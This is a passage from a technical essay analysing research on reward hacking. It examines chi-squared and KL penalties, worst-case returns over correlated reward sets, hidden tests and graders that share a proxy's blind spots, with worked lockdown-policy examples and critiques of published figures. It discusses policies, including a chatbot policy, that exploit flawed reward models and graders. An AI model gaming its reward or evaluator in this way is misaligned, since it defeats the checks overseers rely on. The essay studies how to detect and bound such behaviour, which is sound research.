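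Coste and colleagues are more positive about ensembles, as their title indicates, and one weak result on one task doesn't refute them. Liu and colleagues consider the two approaches compatible, since a designer could use an ensemble as the proxy and apply Max-Min to it.

### When the grader shares the proxy's blind spots

The same reasoning applies to the grader. If a large reward model and a small one both score confident answers above correct ones, a policy can become more confident and less correct while both scores rise. The evaluator would see no gap between the scores and conclude that nothing was wrong. This problem is built into the design of Gao and colleagues, because the proxy learns only from the gold model's labels and so can't learn about anything that the gold model misses. Their curves measure how well a small network imitates a large one under optimization pressure, but not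 whether people would agree with the large one.

Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy could also hack the 8-billion-parameter grader if it was trained hard enough on it. They therefore didn't train a chatbot on the grader for comparison, though they had trained policies on the true reward in the other tasks. The grader's scores can still be informative about policies that never trained on it, but the chatbot task has no benchmark for how much improvement was possible. The best gain of 0.57 could be most of what was available or very little of it.

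GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, also graded the trained policies by comparing their answers with the reference model's and picking the better one. For each penalty, the comparison used the penalty strength with the best true score.

| Penalty | Median true score | Median win rate | Range of win rates over five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 16.94 | 52.8% | 52.0% to 54.0% |
| KL | 16.81 | 51.5% | 11.9% to 53.8% |

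The graders' results agree for the chi-squared penalty. All five policies won slightly more than half of their comparisons, and a gain of 0.57 on the larger reward model corresponds to a win rate about three percentage points above 50%.

One of the KL policies won only 11.9% of its comparisons when judged by GPT-4o-mini, and Laidlaw and colleagues count it as a case of reward hacking. But the larger reward model, which supplies the "true" reward, seems to have given it a nearly normal score. The larger model's scores for the five KL policies have a median of 16.81 and a standard deviation of 0.27, so none can be lower than about 16.1, which is about 0.3 below the reference model's score. This assumes that both sets of figures describe the same five policies, as they appear to.

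At least one of the graders must be wrong about that policy. GPT-4o-mini's judgment doesn't settle which, because it is also a language model with its own biases. Using two graders from different sources can reveal a failure that one of them would miss, and the worst seed is worth examining as closely as the median.

Human raters are the natural way to break such a tie, and they have confirmed the basic pattern. When Stiennon and colleagues trained models to write summaries in 2020, raters at first preferred the results of optimising a learned reward, but eventually the summaries got worse. Laidlaw and colleagues write that heavy optimisation of such a reward ends in nonsense, which any reader can spot, but a subtle error in a fluent answer is harder to catch. A rater in a hurry may miss the same things as the reward model, especially since reward models learn from such raters' choices. Human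 checks are therefore most informative when the raters have more time, expertise or access to sources than the people whose preferences trained the proxy.

### Hidden tests and withheld criteria

Hidden software tests avoid part of this problem because they run the program instead of judging how it looks. They also most closely resemble the test for political cost in Pandemic, since the evaluator knows what training left out.

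That is true only if the evaluator withholds all the tests of one kind. Suppose a programming task has 100 tests, of which 70 check that the output is correct and 30 check that the program runs fast enough. If the evaluator hides a random half, both halves measure correctness and speed. A policy that does well on the visible half and badly on the hidden half has overfitted to the visible tests, but neither feature was unseen. If the evaluator instead hides all 30 speed tests, speed is an unseen feature in the same sense as political cost.

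The gap between visible and hidden scores also needs a baseline, because the hidden tests may simply be harder. Suppose the reference model solves 40% of the tasks under the visible tests and 30% under the hidden ones, and training raises these figures to 90% and 45%. The final gap is 45 points, but 10 of those were there before training. It is more useful to compare the gains, which are 50 points on the visible tests and 15 on the hidden ones. The policy isn't reward hacking, since its hidden score went up, but most of the visible improvement didn't carry over to the hidden tests.

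Small samples can easily make such a result imprecise. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the 15-point hidden gain is nearly 10 points with 50 tasks in each measurement and just under 5 points with 200.

Designers can apply the same idea to answers that no program can check by withholding some grading criteria from training. For example, a designer might train a medical chatbot on whether it names the right condition and the right treatment, but not on whether it asks about other drugs. These probably go together in the reference model's answers, because a thorough answer tends to do all three. Since training rewards only the first two, the third could improve with them, stay the same or disappear. Unlike a single score from an 8-billion-parameter grader, a separate score for the third criterion shows which of these happened, and the designer can then add that criterion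 to the reward.

Criteria still have some of the problems of reward models, because someone has to judge whether an answer meets them. If the same language model grades both the training criteria and the withheld ones, a mistake in how it interprets answers can raise both scores. Using a different grader for the withheld criteria, or having people check a sample of the grades, would reduce that risk.

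Any hidden grader also becomes less reliable as designers use it to make choices. If a designer picks the best of nine penalty strengths by the grader's scores, the winner's score is likely to be a little too high because it was selected for being high. Laidlaw and colleagues chose their penalty strengths using the larger reward model, so GPT-4o-mini's win rates are the fairer test of the winners. A designer who tries many versions needs another set of tests or criteria to use only at the end.

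## The view that the score should be the worst reward consistent with the proxy

A city about to adopt a lockdown program must judge it without access to the true reward. It has only the proxy, a record of how earlier governments behaved, and a belief that the proxy tracked what mattered reasonably well on that record. Liu and colleagues use only these to score the new policy. Among all the rewards that fit the belief, they find the one under which the policy does worst and report its return on that reward. If that return beats the reference policy's, the new policy is an improvement whichever of those rewards is the true one.

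A single hidden reward can't offer this protection, since the Pandemic verdicts changed with the weight on political cost. The worst-case score also allows for features that nobody has thought to list, as long as the reward that includes them fits the belief. However, the score's reliability depends on how accurate the belief is, and it can fail a policy that would do well under the true reward.

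### The correlated reward set

The belief takes the form of a correlation level $r$. The *correlated reward set* contains every reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy, a fixed mean $M$ and a fixed standard deviation $V$, all measured on the reference policy's behaviour:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{corr}}=\big\{R:\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[R]=M,\ \ \text{sd}_{\text{ref}}(R)=V,\ \ \text{corr}_{\text{ref}}(R,R_{\text{proxy}})=r\big\}.$$

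The mean and standard deviation have to be fixed because shifting a reward or scaling it up doesn't change its correlation with the proxy. Without a limit on $V$, someone could multiply a reward by a million and make any shortfall a million times larger. Liu and colleagues set $M=0$ and $V=1$, so a policy's return on any reward in the set is normalised and the reference policy scores 0. Other values of $M$ and $V$ would shift and stretch the scores without changing the ranking.

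A reward only has to be consistent with the proxy to belong to the set, so it can score two nearly identical days very differently. Liu and colleagues therefore also offer a narrower version, limited to weighted sums of named features.

### A formula for the worst case

The worst reward consistent with the proxy can be found exactly, even though there are infinitely many candidates. Liu and colleagues derive it with Lagrange multipliers, and their proof that it is optimal suggests a shorter derivation.

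Write $P$ for the proxy, rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and $L$ for the density ratio. Let $E$ be the new policy's normalised proxy return. The policy's return on a reward $R$ is the reference policy's average of $L\cdot R$. Since $R$ averages zero there, this equals the average of $(L-1)\cdot R$. Now split both factors into a part that runs along the proxy and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it:

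$$L-1=E\,P+L_\perp,\qquad R=r\,P+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;U.$$

The coefficient $E$ appears because the average of $L\cdot P$ is the policy's proxy return, and $r$ appears because every reward in the set has that correlation. $U$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with $P$, but is otherwise free. Multiplying the two expressions and averaging removes the cross terms:

$$J(\pi,R)=r\,E+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[L_\perp U].$$

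Every reward in the set gives the policy the same $rE$, so the whole uncertainty lies in $U$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of $L_\perp U$ can't fall below minus the root-mean-square size of $L_\perp$. The mean square of $L-1$ is the chi-squared divergence, and the part along the proxy accounts for $E^2$ of it. The remainder therefore has size $\sqrt{\chi^2-E^2}$, and the lowest return is

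$$\text{worst case}=r\,E-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-E^2}.$$

The worst-case score comes from setting $U$ to $-L_\perp$, rescaled to standard deviation 1. This $U$ is low wherever the policy spends more time than the proxy reward accounts for.

The three-row miniature from the start can test the formula. With only three pairs, fixing the mean, spread and correlation leaves two rewards in the set, and the formula gives −0.42 for the lower return. This equals the normalised true return found earlier, so in the miniature the true reward is the worst one consistent with the proxy.

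### Two policies with the same proxy score

Suppose a reference policy spends a quarter of its time on each of four kinds of day. The proxy measures only infections, and the designer believes $r=0.6$. Two new policies each raise the share of days with few infections from 50% to 80%.

| Kind of day | Proxy | Reference policy | Policy A | Policy B | Worst reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few infections, strict rules | +1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.53 |
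| Few infections, moderate rules | +1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.73 |
| Many infections, strict rules | −1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.60 |
| Many infections, moderate rules | −1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.60 |

Both policies have a normalised proxy return of 0.6, so they rank equally under the proxy. Policy A has density ratios of 1.6, 1.6, 0.4 and 0.4, which give a chi-squared divergence of 0.36, equal to $E^2$. This leaves no remainder to penalise, so A's worst case is $0.6\times 0.6=0.36$. Every other reward in the set also gives A 0.36.

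Policy B gets most of its healthy days through strict rules. Its chi-squared divergence is 1.08, which leaves a remainder of $\sqrt{1.08-0.36}\approx 0.85$. Its worst-case score is therefore $0.36-0.8\times 0.85\approx -0.32$. Under the most favourable reward in the set, it would score about 1.04.

The reward under which B does badly isn't absurd. It makes a healthy day under strict rules nearly as bad as a day with many infections, roughly as heavy political damage from those rules would. The proxy provides no evidence against this reward, because it gives strict and moderate rules the same score. This uncertainty doesn't affect Policy A, because A keeps the reference policy's balance between healthy days under strict rules and healthy days under moderate ones.

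### What a positive score guarantees

Liu and colleagues state the guarantee as a theorem. If the true reward is in the correlated reward set and the policy visits no uncovered pairs, then

$$J(\pi,R_{\text{true}})-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R_{\text{true}})\ \ge\ r\,E-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-E^2}.$$

The proof takes one step: the true reward is one of the rewards in the set, so the return on it can't be below the minimum. (The theorem as printed assumes that the true reward has standard deviation 1. Otherwise the right-hand side needs a factor of $V$.)

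The designer needs only a lower bound on the correlation $r$. For any policy with a positive normalised proxy return, the worst case rises with $r$, so a guarantee calculated at 0.6 still holds if the real correlation is 0.8, but may not hold if it is 0.4.

ORPO rests on an earlier bound of the same kind. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that, in standard deviations of the true reward, the true improvement is at least

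$$\frac{1}{r}\Big(E-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

Their proof applies Cauchy–Schwarz to the whole density ratio without first removing the component along the proxy. The bound therefore penalizes a policy for moving towards high-proxy pairs, even when it does so evenly. It can never exceed the worst-case formula, which gives the exact minimum. The bound is 0.20 for policy A, where the exact minimum is 0.36, and −0.39 for policy B, where the exact minimum is −0.32.

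Liu and colleagues call ORPO's worst-case guarantee weak. That is fair as a description of its size, but the weaker bound passes exactly the same policies. Rearranging either expression shows that, when $E$ is positive, it exceeds zero if and only if

$$E^2>(1-r^2)\,\chi^2.$$

The exact worst case and ORPO's bound can still rank passing policies differently. A policy with occupancies of 0.60, 0.38, 0.01 and 0.01 ranks below A on the exact worst case, where it scores 0.33, but above A on ORPO's bound, where it scores 0.25.

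The condition is easier to interpret after dividing by $\chi^2$. The ratio $c=E/\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is the correlation, under the reference policy, between the density ratio and the proxy, and a policy passes when $c^2+r^2>1$. Policy B has $c\approx 0.58$, so it would need a proxy with $r$ above 0.82. If the designer assumes only $r=0.3$, a policy needs $c$ above 0.95 to pass. It would have to shift its time towards each pair almost exactly in proportion to the pair's proxy reward, which few policies that strongly optimize a reward will do.

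### How the trained policies score

Liu and colleagues report worst-case scores for sixteen trained policies. The table adds the value of $c$ that each environment's correlation level requires.

| Environment | $r$ | $c$ needed to pass | ORPO | ORPO\* | Max-Min | Linear Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | 0.95 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268.31 | −11,900 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | 0.71 | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63.29 | −682,000 |
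| Glucose | 0.9 | 0.44 | −27.54 | −8.79 | −1.71 | – |
| Tomato | 0.4 | 0.92 | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 | – |
| Language model | 0.4 | 0.92 | −1.84 | – | −0.10 | – |

All sixteen scores are negative, so the method certifies none of these policies as better than the reference policy. Yet fifteen of them beat the reference on the hidden true reward. A negative score means only that the policy does worse than the reference under at least one reward in the set.

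Max-Min's own negative scores are more surprising. Copying the reference policy earns exactly 0, so a policy that maximised the worst case could not score below 0. Max-Min should usually be able to learn such a copy, since several of the reference policies are themselves clones. Either training fell well short of maximising the worst case, or the density ratio estimates are badly wrong, as a score of minus five million standard deviations suggests.

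Max-Min has the best score in four of the five environments. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Max-Min trains on the quantity reported in the table. The difference in tuning also helps Max-Min. In Pandemic, another ORPO policy from Liu and colleagues' search scores −292,000 at the same $r$, 18 times closer to zero than the ORPO score in the table. Max-Min's −63.29 is still far better, so tuning can't explain the whole gap.

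In Tomato, ORPO\* beats Max-Min on this measure despite never training on it. ORPO\* also does better than plain ORPO in all four environments where both appear. These two methods differ only in how the discriminator is trained, so a good estimate of where the policy goes seems to help even without the worst-case objective.

Two scores from the wider search in Traffic are probably missing a minus sign. They are printed as 1,200 for ORPO at $r=0.1$ and 46,200 at $r=0.2$, which would certify enormous improvements. But the policy with 1,200 has a true return of −1,063.75, below the reference policy's −1,004.33, and its neighbours in the search have large negative scores.

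### Training for one correlation and testing at another

The published scores for Tomato allow a direct check on the training. Liu and colleagues trained Max-Min policies at several correlation levels and evaluated each at all four levels below.

| Level used in training | Worst case at 0.1 | At 0.4 | At 0.7 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.34 | −1.12 | −0.74 | −0.27 |
| 0.4 | −1.66 | −1.37 | −0.70 | −0.05 |
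| 0.7 | −2.10 | −1.82 | −1.33 | −0.66 |
| 0.9 | −9.10 | −8.92 | −7.60 | −5.49 |

If training worked perfectly, the policy trained at a given level would have the best score at that level. This happens only at 0.1. At 0.9, the policy trained at that level scores −5.49, while the policy trained at 0.4 scores −0.05.

Liu and colleagues conclude that moderate levels give more robust policies because training at a high level relies too much on the proxy. That could explain why the policy trained at 0.9 does badly at 0.1, but not why it does badly at 0.9, where that much reliance on the proxy is part of the assumption. Difficult optimisation is a more natural explanation, though some of the mismatch may arise because the scores leave out uncovered pairs.

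Another problem with units is that the proxy and worst-case columns probably use different ones, at least in Tomato. The four scores for the policy trained at 0.4 follow the formula closely if its normalised proxy return is about 0.8, but the paper reports a proxy score of 4.68. If the units also differ in Glucose, the limit of 239 calculated earlier for normalised returns there was too high, and the reported true score of 6,300 is even less credible.

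### Where the correlation level comes from

The score depends on $r$, and neither Liu and colleagues nor Laidlaw and colleagues have a principled way to choose it. Liu and colleagues' stated rule is to choose the $r$ that gives the best worst-case return. This can be a reasonable way to pick a policy, but it's a poor way to decide how much to trust the proxy. A higher $r$ shrinks the possible disagreement between the proxy and the true reward, so it tends to improve the score even if the policy stays the same. Policy B, for example, fails at $r=0.6$ with −0.32 and passes at $r=0.9$ with +0.17. In Glucose, the rule selected 0.9, the highest value in the search.

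The choice of level in Tomato doesn't follow the rule. The chosen level, 0.4, has the seventh-best worst case of the nine, at −1.37, while 0.2 has −0.72. The policy trained at 0.4 has the highest true return and the lowest uncovered occupancy of the nine, and either could have influenced the choice.

A more convincing approach, which Liu and colleagues suggest but did not try, is to measure the correlation. The designer would sample the reference policy's behaviour, have people rate it for what matters, and compare the ratings with the proxy. In the lockdown case, experts could judge the overall results of decisions that governments have already made. They wouldn't need to see the new policy, so the designer could do this check before anyone ran it.

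Fisher's z-transformation gives a confidence interval for the true correlation, based on the sample correlation. With 100 independent ratings and a measured correlation of 0.7, the 95% interval runs from about 0.58 to 0.79. A cautious evaluator would use the lower end, 0.58, and a policy with $c=0.75$ that passes at 0.7 would then fail. A hundred consecutive days of one pandemic would give a wider interval, because neighbouring days are too similar to count as independent evidence.

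This qualifies the claim that the worst-case score works without the true reward. The score needs no true ratings of the new policy's behaviour, but justifying the value of $r$ requires at least some true ratings of the reference policy's behaviour.

The choice of $r$ also has a large effect on training. Dividing Max-Min's objective by $r$ gives the penalty a strength of $\sqrt{1-r^2}/r$ relative to the normalised proxy return. This strength falls from 9.9 at $r=0.1$ to 0.48 at $r=0.9$, while ORPO's, $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, falls only from 0.99 to 0.44. Misjudging $r$ therefore changes Max-Min's behaviour much more than ORPO's.

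### Other assumptions and the distances they produce

The correlated reward set is one of several ways to describe what a designer believes about the true reward. Each description leads to its own measure of how far a policy has moved from the reference policy.

The simplest assumption is that the proxy is off by at most some amount $k$ on every pair. The true improvement is then at least the proxy improvement minus $k$ times the sum of the absolute differences in occupancy. That sum is 0.6 for policy A and 0.9 for policy B, so A passes if $k$ is below 1 and B passes if $k$ is below two thirds. Laidlaw and colleagues reject this assumption because proxies in realistic tasks can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in certain states. For example, when a car parks on the on-ramp, the error in average speed as a measure of traffic flow has no useful upper limit.

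Jessica Taylor's *quantilizers*, from 2016, limit the damage without assuming that the proxy is accurate. A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's possible choices by the proxy, keeps the top fraction $q$, and picks among them at random with their original relative frequencies. No choice becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so if the true reward includes a hidden penalty that is never negative, the expected penalty also grows by a factor of at most $1/q$.

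The relevant distance here is the largest density ratio, which is 1.6 for A and 2.8 for B. A hidden cost that averages 1 under the reference policy could average at most 1.6 under A and 2.8 under B. This limits the harm but doesn't guarantee an improvement, since even an increase from 1 to 1.6 could outweigh the policy's gain on the proxy. In the four-pair example, a quantilizer with $q=0.5$ would spend half its time on each kind of healthy day. Its worst case over the correlated reward set would be 0.6, the highest any policy could achieve.

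The KL penalty common in chatbot training also corresponds to a set of rewards. Brekelmans and colleagues analysed this correspondence in 2022. For a penalty of strength $\lambda$, it takes the form

$$J(\pi,R_{\text{proxy}})-\lambda\,\text{KL}=\min_{\Delta}\ J(\pi,R_{\text{proxy}}-\Delta),\qquad\text{where } \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{\Delta/\lambda}\big]\le 1.$$

The penalised score is the policy's return after the most harmful deduction $\Delta$ that satisfies the condition on the right. The exponential severely restricts large deductions, even on rare pairs. If the reference policy spends one ten-thousandth of its time on a pair, the deduction there can be at most about $9.2\lambda$.

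The correlated reward set allows much lower rewards, down to −80 when $r=0.6$ and the proxy value on that pair is zero. A KL penalty of ordinary strength therefore protects against modest errors on rare answers, while the chi-squared penalty also protects against severe ones. This fits the language-model results, where the KL penalty prevented a collapse only at high strengths.

| Assumption about the true reward | Distance from the reference policy | Policy A | Policy B |
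|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation $r$ with the proxy, fixed spread | Remainder, $\sqrt{\chi^2-E^2}$ | 0 | 0.85 |
| Proxy off by at most $k$ on any pair | Sum of absolute occupancy differences | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Hidden cost, never negative, with a known average | Largest density ratio | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Deductions with a limited exponential average | KL divergence | 0.19 | 0.45 |

All four distances favour A over B. Only the correlated reward set lets A move away from the reference policy without a penalty, because it is the only one that uses the proxy's correlation with the true reward as evidence that moving towards high-proxy pairs is worthwhile.

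The link between penalties and worst cases is older than Max-Min. As Liu and colleagues recount, Derman, Geist and Mannor proved in 2021 that training with an entropy penalty, which favours some randomness in a policy's actions, amounts to preparing for uncertain rewards. The same holds for a squared penalty. These results concern *rectangular* sets, in which the reward for one state can take its worst value regardless of the rewards in other states. The assumption that the proxy is off by at most $k$ has this form. Rectangularity makes the worst case easy to calculate but often too pessimistic, because every state's reward can take its worst value at once.

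The correlated reward set limits the reward's variance across all state-action pairs jointly, so a reward that is extremely low on one pair can vary less on the others. *Solving Non-Rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (2023), by Gadot, Derman and colleagues, studies joint limits of this type and connects them to a penalty on how often a policy visits each state. For example, if the squared errors in the reward sum to at most $\alpha^2$ over all pairs, the worst-case return is the proxy return minus $\alpha\sqrt{\sum\mu_\pi^2}$.

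That penalty grows as a policy concentrates on fewer pairs, whether or not the reference policy concentrated on them too. A program that copied a very repetitive government would receive a large penalty under this assumption. It would receive none under the correlated reward set, which is based on the proxy being somewhat trustworthy for the behavior in the government's record.

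## The view that the reward family should be limited to named features, including unseen ones

The correlated reward set includes absurd rewards, such as one that assigns a very high value to a day with 40 infections and a very low value to a day with 41. A policy that scores badly only because of a reward like this may have nothing wrong with it, and the score doesn't show the designer anything to fix.

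Liu and colleagues' narrower version rules out such rewards by limiting the family to weighted sums of named features. The designer claims to know which features matter, but not their weights. Each reward in the family then describes priorities a person could plausibly have, and a health official can read the worst one as a short list of weights.

Shrinking the family can only raise a worst-case score. When the family is limited to the proxy's own features, Max-Min's worst-case score in Traffic rises from −268.31 to −0.06, and ORPO's in Pandemic rises from about −5.3 million to −2.41. However, the smaller family protects against an omitted feature, such as political cost, only if someone has put it on the list.

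### Doing at least as well as an expert on every feature

The idea is older than the work on reward hacking. In apprenticeship learning, software observes an expert, such as a skilled driver, and has to do well on the expert's reward without ever receiving it. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng proposed treating this reward as a weighted sum of known features. A policy's gain over the expert $E$ then depends only on its feature averages:

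$$J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_E,R)=\sum_k w_k\,\big(m_k(\pi)-m_k(\pi_E)\big),$$

where $w_k$ is the weight on feature $k$ and $m_k(\pi)$ is the feature's average under the policy's occupancy. If the squares of the weights add up to at most 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits any loss to the distance between the two lists of averages. A policy that closely matches the expert's averages therefore earns nearly the same return under every such weighting.

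Matching the expert leaves no room to improve on it. Syed and Schapire (2008) assumed in addition that the designer knows whether more of each feature is good or bad. With every feature signed so that higher is better, the weights can be any non-negative numbers that add up to one. The worst weighting puts everything on the feature where the policy gains least, so the worst-case gain is

$$\min_k\big(m_k(\pi)-m_k(\pi_E)\big).$$

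A policy that equals or beats the expert on every feature is therefore at least as good under every weighting.

The earlier example with four kinds of day shows the difference. Suppose each day scores +1 or −1 on infection control and, on a second feature called leniency, +1 for moderate rules or −1 for strict ones. The reference policy, which serves as the expert, averages 0 on both features. Policy A averages 0.6 on infection control and 0 on leniency, while Policy B averages 0.6 and −0.6. Abbeel and Ng's bound allows for a loss of up to 0.6 under A, even though A is no worse than the reference on either feature. Syed and Schapire's worst-case gain is 0 for A and −0.6 for B.

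Neither guarantee uses a proxy reward, so a bad proxy can't invalidate either one. But a designer who has good reason to trust the infection count as a proxy gets no benefit from that knowledge.

### The linear worst-case return

Liu and colleagues combine a list of features with the correlation level. Their *linear worst-case return* is the policy's lowest return over all rewards $R_w=\sum_k w_k f_k$ that have non-negative weights and satisfy

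$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[R_w]=0,\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[R_w^2]=1,\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[R_w P]=r,$$

where $P$ is the normalised proxy. The condition on the mean is harmless if the evaluator first shifts each feature to average zero under the reference policy. Features that are all costs need such a shift, because a positively weighted sum of costs can't otherwise average zero.

In the four-day example, the two features are uncorrelated under the reference policy and each has a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is infection control, so a correlation level of 0.6 sets the weight on infection control at 0.6. The variance condition then sets the weight on leniency at 0.8. This is the only reward in the family, and it gives A a return of 0.36 and B a return of $0.6\times0.6-0.8\times0.6=-0.12$.

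B's worst case over all correlated rewards was lower, at −0.32. The reward that produced this score penalised strict rules only on days with few infections. A weighted sum of these two features can't do that, because it has to penalise strict rules equally on every day.

The smaller family can miss plausible preferences. In the lockdown simulator, for example, the public objects to strict rules mainly when few people are ill. No weighted sum of infections and strictness can express this preference, so an evaluator who wants to cover it has to add political cost as a separate feature.

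### How whitening changes the signs

With more features, the calculation needs a matrix $Q$ that holds the reference policy's average of each product $f_jf_k$. For features shifted to average zero, $Q$ contains their variances and covariances. Liu and colleagues *whiten* the features, which means replacing them with mixtures $\tilde f=Q^{-1/2}f$ that are uncorrelated and have standard deviation 1. The variance condition then requires only that the squares of the new weights add up to 1, and each weight has its own formula:

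$$\tilde w_j=\max\Big(0,\ \frac{q_j}{2\lambda}\Big),\qquad \lambda<0.$$

Here $q_j$ is the policy's average on whitened feature $j$, less the part that the mean and correlation conditions account for, and $\lambda$ is the multiplier for the variance condition. Since $\lambda$ is negative, features on which the policy falls short get positive weights. (The formula in the paper's main text has an extra minus sign, which would favour the policy's strengths instead. The later derivation has the sign right.)

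Taking the maximum with zero keeps the weights on the whitened features non-negative. An appendix proves that whitening turns $Q$ into the identity matrix, but it doesn't show that non-negative whitened weights are equivalent to non-negative original weights, which isn't true in general.

If two features have standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.6, a whitened weight of 1 on the first mixture and 0 on the second satisfies the non-negativity condition. Converted back to the original features, these weights are about 1.19 and −0.40. If the second feature is political cost, signed so that higher is better, this reward increases with political damage, which the condition was supposed to prevent.

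The opposite error occurs when the correlation is −0.6. A reward that uses only the first feature is reasonable, but the rule excludes it because its whitened weights are about 0.95 and −0.32. Wrongly including rewards in the family can therefore make the reported score too low, and wrongly excluding them can make it too high. The two conditions agree only if the features are uncorrelated under the reference policy.

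Different ways of whitening also give different answers. Liu and colleagues name the Cholesky decomposition, but their formula looks like a symmetric square root. With Cholesky, the whitened weights of 1 and 0 in the first example convert back to 1 and 0, and changing the order of the features changes which rewards qualify. Neither the whitening method nor the order of the features reflects anything the designer believes about lockdowns.

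With only three or four features, an evaluator can avoid the problem by using a computer to search the possible weights on a fine grid and discard every reward with a negative original weight. This search is feasible because, once the features average zero, the correlation and variance conditions leave only a curve of possible weights for three features and a surface for four.

### Adding the features that training lacked

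Liu and colleagues calculate the linear worst case twice for each policy, first with the proxy's features and then with the true reward's features. The second version, which they call Linear Worst\*, adds commute time in Traffic and political cost in Pandemic. None of the policies trained with the additional feature.

| Policy | Traffic, proxy's features | Traffic, true reward's features | Pandemic, proxy's features | Pandemic, true reward's features |
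|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | −0.69 | −0.83 | −2.41 | −2.65 |
| ORPO\* | −0.44 | −0.45 | −1.36 | −1.36 |
| Max-Min | −0.06 | −0.06 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| Linear Max-Min | 0.20 | −0.12 | 0.65 | −0.17 |

Linear Max-Min's 0.20 and 0.65 are the only positive scores in the table. Taken at face value, they mean that the policy beats the reference policy under every acceptable weighting of the proxy's features. Neither guarantee holds once the list of features includes the unseen one. Liu and colleagues conclude that Linear Max-Min loses some of its advantage when its assumptions about the features are wrong, while Max-Min is robust to the change.

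The two environments test different changes to the feature list, though. In Pandemic, the second list adds political cost to the first. Every reward in the smaller family is also in the larger one, with a weight of zero on political cost, so an exact calculation with the larger family could not raise the score. In Traffic, commute time replaces velocity. This removes rewards that depend on velocity and adds rewards that depend on commute time, so a score could have gone up.

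Max-Min's scores also stay the same for different reasons in Pandemic and Traffic. In Pandemic, neither Max-Min nor ORPO\* incurs any political cost, so no weight on it can change their scores. In Traffic, nearly all the weight in Max-Min's worst reward is on headway, which is on both lists, so the swap leaves that reward almost the same. This is reassuring about commute time, but it doesn't show that Max-Min would do well if some other feature were missing.

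Linear Max-Min has the best score in Pandemic and the second best in Traffic, even with the unseen features included. By this measure, training on an incomplete list seems to have been better in Pandemic than using no list at all.

### What the adversarial weights reveal

Liu and colleagues also publish the *adversarial weights*, the weights in each policy's worst reward, and suggest that designers use them to find and fix weak points in the proxy. For example, political cost has a weight of 0.95 for ORPO and 0.97 for Linear Max-Min. These are the two policies that incur political cost, so the weights identify a real omission from the proxy.

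But a large weight isn't enough to show neglect. In the four-day example, A and B both have weights of 0.6 on infection control and 0.8 on leniency, because the family contains only one reward, yet only B neglects leniency. Multiplying each weight by the change in the feature's average reveals the difference, with a contribution of 0 for A and −0.48 for B. If these products were published, a designer could learn much more from them than from the weights.

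It is also unclear which features the published weights apply to. The squares of whitened weights must add up to 1, and the squares of the published weights add up to between 0.92 and 1.03 in twelve of the sixteen sets. Liu and colleagues read these numbers as weights on individual features such as headway and infections, but the sums suggest that they are weights on whitened mixtures of features. If so, part of a large "headway" weight could belong to velocity.

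One of the four exceptions affects the certificates. The squared weights behind Linear Max-Min's score of 0.65 in Pandemic sum to only 0.05. If these are whitened weights, the reward they define has far less variance than the family requires, and the score may not be a valid worst case.

Liu and colleagues also draw opposite conclusions from the Traffic weights at different points in the paper. During Linear Max-Min's training, the weight on acceleration rises as high as 2, while the weight on headway stays below about 0.05 and settles near zero, which they take to mean that headway is comparatively harmless. In the evaluation of the trained policy, headway has a weight of 0.76 and acceleration 0.07, and they call headway the feature most exposed to reward hacking. The two sets of weights may be on different scales, but a designer couldn't tell from them which feature to repair.

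### A feature that never varies under the reference policy

Unseen features cause a problem that would remain even if the evaluator calculated everything exactly. All three conditions on the reward are averages over the reference policy's behaviour. If a feature never varies in that behaviour, it is zero throughout it after shifting, so its weight doesn't affect the mean, the variance or the correlation. The weight can therefore be arbitrarily large without violating any condition, and the lowest return for a policy that makes the feature worse is minus infinity.

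To see this, add a fifth kind of day to the example, on which the government closes everything. Infections are low, the rules are strict, and political cost scores −1, compared with 0 on the other four kinds of day. The reference policy never closes everything. Policy C is the same as A except that it moves 1% of its time from ordinary strict days with few infections to total closure. Its averages on infection control and leniency are still 0.6 and 0, so its return is

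$$0.36-0.01\,w,$$

where $w$ is the weight on political cost. At a weight of 10 the return is 0.26, and it reaches zero at 36. At 1,000 it is −9.64. All of these rewards belong to the family, so C has no finite worst case, although it differs from A on only one day in a hundred. If C closed everything on one day in a million, it still wouldn't have one.

The same thing can happen with a combination of features. Suppose the sum of infection control and leniency never changes under the reference policy. Adding the same amount to both weights then leaves all three conditions satisfied. There would again be no limit to how low a policy that gets worse on both features could score, even though each feature varies a lot under the reference policy.

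Pandemic seems to be a case where a single feature never varies. The reference policy's two raw returns are both −12.01, so its political cost averages zero to within rounding. Political cost is presumably never negative, so an average of exactly zero would mean the policy never incurs any. Because the returns are rounded, though, the policy might occasionally incur a tiny political cost.

If the inference is right, the exact unseen-feature scores for ORPO and Linear Max-Min are minus infinity, and the published −2.65 and −0.17 need another explanation. Liu and colleagues say that ORPO\* and Max-Min get a political weight of zero because the political feature averages exactly zero under those policies, which makes the correlation condition inactive for that feature. But the correlation condition depends only on the reference policy, so it would be equally inactive for ORPO and Linear Max-Min.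 ORPO\* and Max-Min differ from those two because political cost has no effect on their returns, so a weight of zero does as well as any other.

### How the finite scores could arise

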